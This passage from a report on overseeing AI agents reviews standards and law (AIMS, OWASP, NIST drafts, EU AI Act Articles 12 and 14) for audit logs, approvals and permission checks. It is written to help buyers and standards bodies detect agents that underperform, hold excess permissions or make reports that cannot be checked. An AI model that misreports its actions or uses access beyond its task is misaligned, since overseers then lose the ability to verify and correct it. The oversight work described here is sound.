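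Laurenzo's audit shows that an operator can use its own logs to detect when an agent performs worse than it did before. The invoice company would have less data, since at 20 sessions a day it would need 350 days of operation to collect 7,000.

### Standards and law

Zhao and colleagues compare common claims about agents with current guidance and law. Their sources include the AI Identity Management System (AIMS), the IETF draft whose minimum audit fields leave out an action's arguments. The sources also include two drafts from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and a list of security risks from OWASP, a software security non-profit.

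| Document | Status and legal force | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| AIMS | Working-group draft of September 2026; creates no legal duty | Audit records that reveal tampering, and approvals tied to a recorded grant |
| OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications | Published in December 2025; voluntary guidance | Logs that include an action's important arguments, such as an email's recipient |
| NIST AI 300-1 | First public draft, July 2026; voluntary | Documentation of models and datasets |
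| NIST AI 200-2 | First public draft, August 2026; voluntary | A framework for evaluating AI systems |
| EU AI Act, Article 12 | Law; applies to high-risk systems from December 2027 or August 2028 | The ability to record events automatically throughout the system's lifetime |

None of the provisions that Zhao and colleagues cite makes an agent's permissions depend on whether its reports were true, but several would help a company set up such a requirement.

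AIMS is the most useful for approvals. Under AIMS, a confirmation in the agent's own interface is not enough without a grant from a separate authorisation server, as in the earlier email example. AIMS also requires versioned policies and an assessment based on recorded evidence. But it leaves the content of the policy and the test for compliance to each organisation, so the company would have to write its own rule for giving an agent more permissions.

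In its list, OWASP recommends logging the arguments, which fills one gap in AIMS. Applying its advice automatically is harder. Zhao and colleagues tested how well five rules based on OWASP guidance identified agents with more permissions than their task required, using 1,187 agent configurations. Together the rules had an F1 score of 0.654, compared with 0.601 for flagging every agent. On two of the six sources of configurations, the rules did slightly worse than flagging everything. The benchmark is the researchers' own, but the result is a reason for the invoice company to have a person decide which permissions the agent needs.

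The draft NIST AI 300-1 covers models and datasets and leaves whole systems to future work. Its template has no field for approval steps, so a company could fill it in without mentioning who approves the agent's merges. Zhao has proposed that NIST also ask what decides whether an action proposed by the model takes effect. NIST AI 200-2 warns that benchmarks often measure stand-ins for the thing of interest. The same warning applies when a company treats a system card's score as its own agent's error rate.

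Only the EU AI Act will impose a legal duty. Under an amendment of July 2026, Article 12 of the Act applies from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products. An agent that screens job applicants is likely to be in the first group, but one that corrects invoice dates is probably in neither.

Even for high-risk systems, Article 12 doesn't specify who must write the log or which records would show whether a particular claim is true. A log written only by the agent's harness might therefore satisfy it, although no one could tell from that log alone whether it was complete. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system can understand its limitations and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. A record that someone clicked "approve" isn't evidence that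 they understood the limitations or were aware of the bias.

Two logging standards may add detail. As of September 2026, the international standard ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft, and the European standard prEN 18229-1 was awaiting approval. Zhao and colleagues couldn't read either.

A company that buys an agent can put some of these requirements into its contract. Zhao and colleagues advise buyers to ask who writes each record behind a vendor's claims, and whether the buyer or its auditor can obtain those records. If a vendor advertises tamper-proof logs, the buyer should ask which record the agent doesn't write. They also recommend that standards bodies require a named second writer for every class of consequential action, and routine comparison of the two logs.
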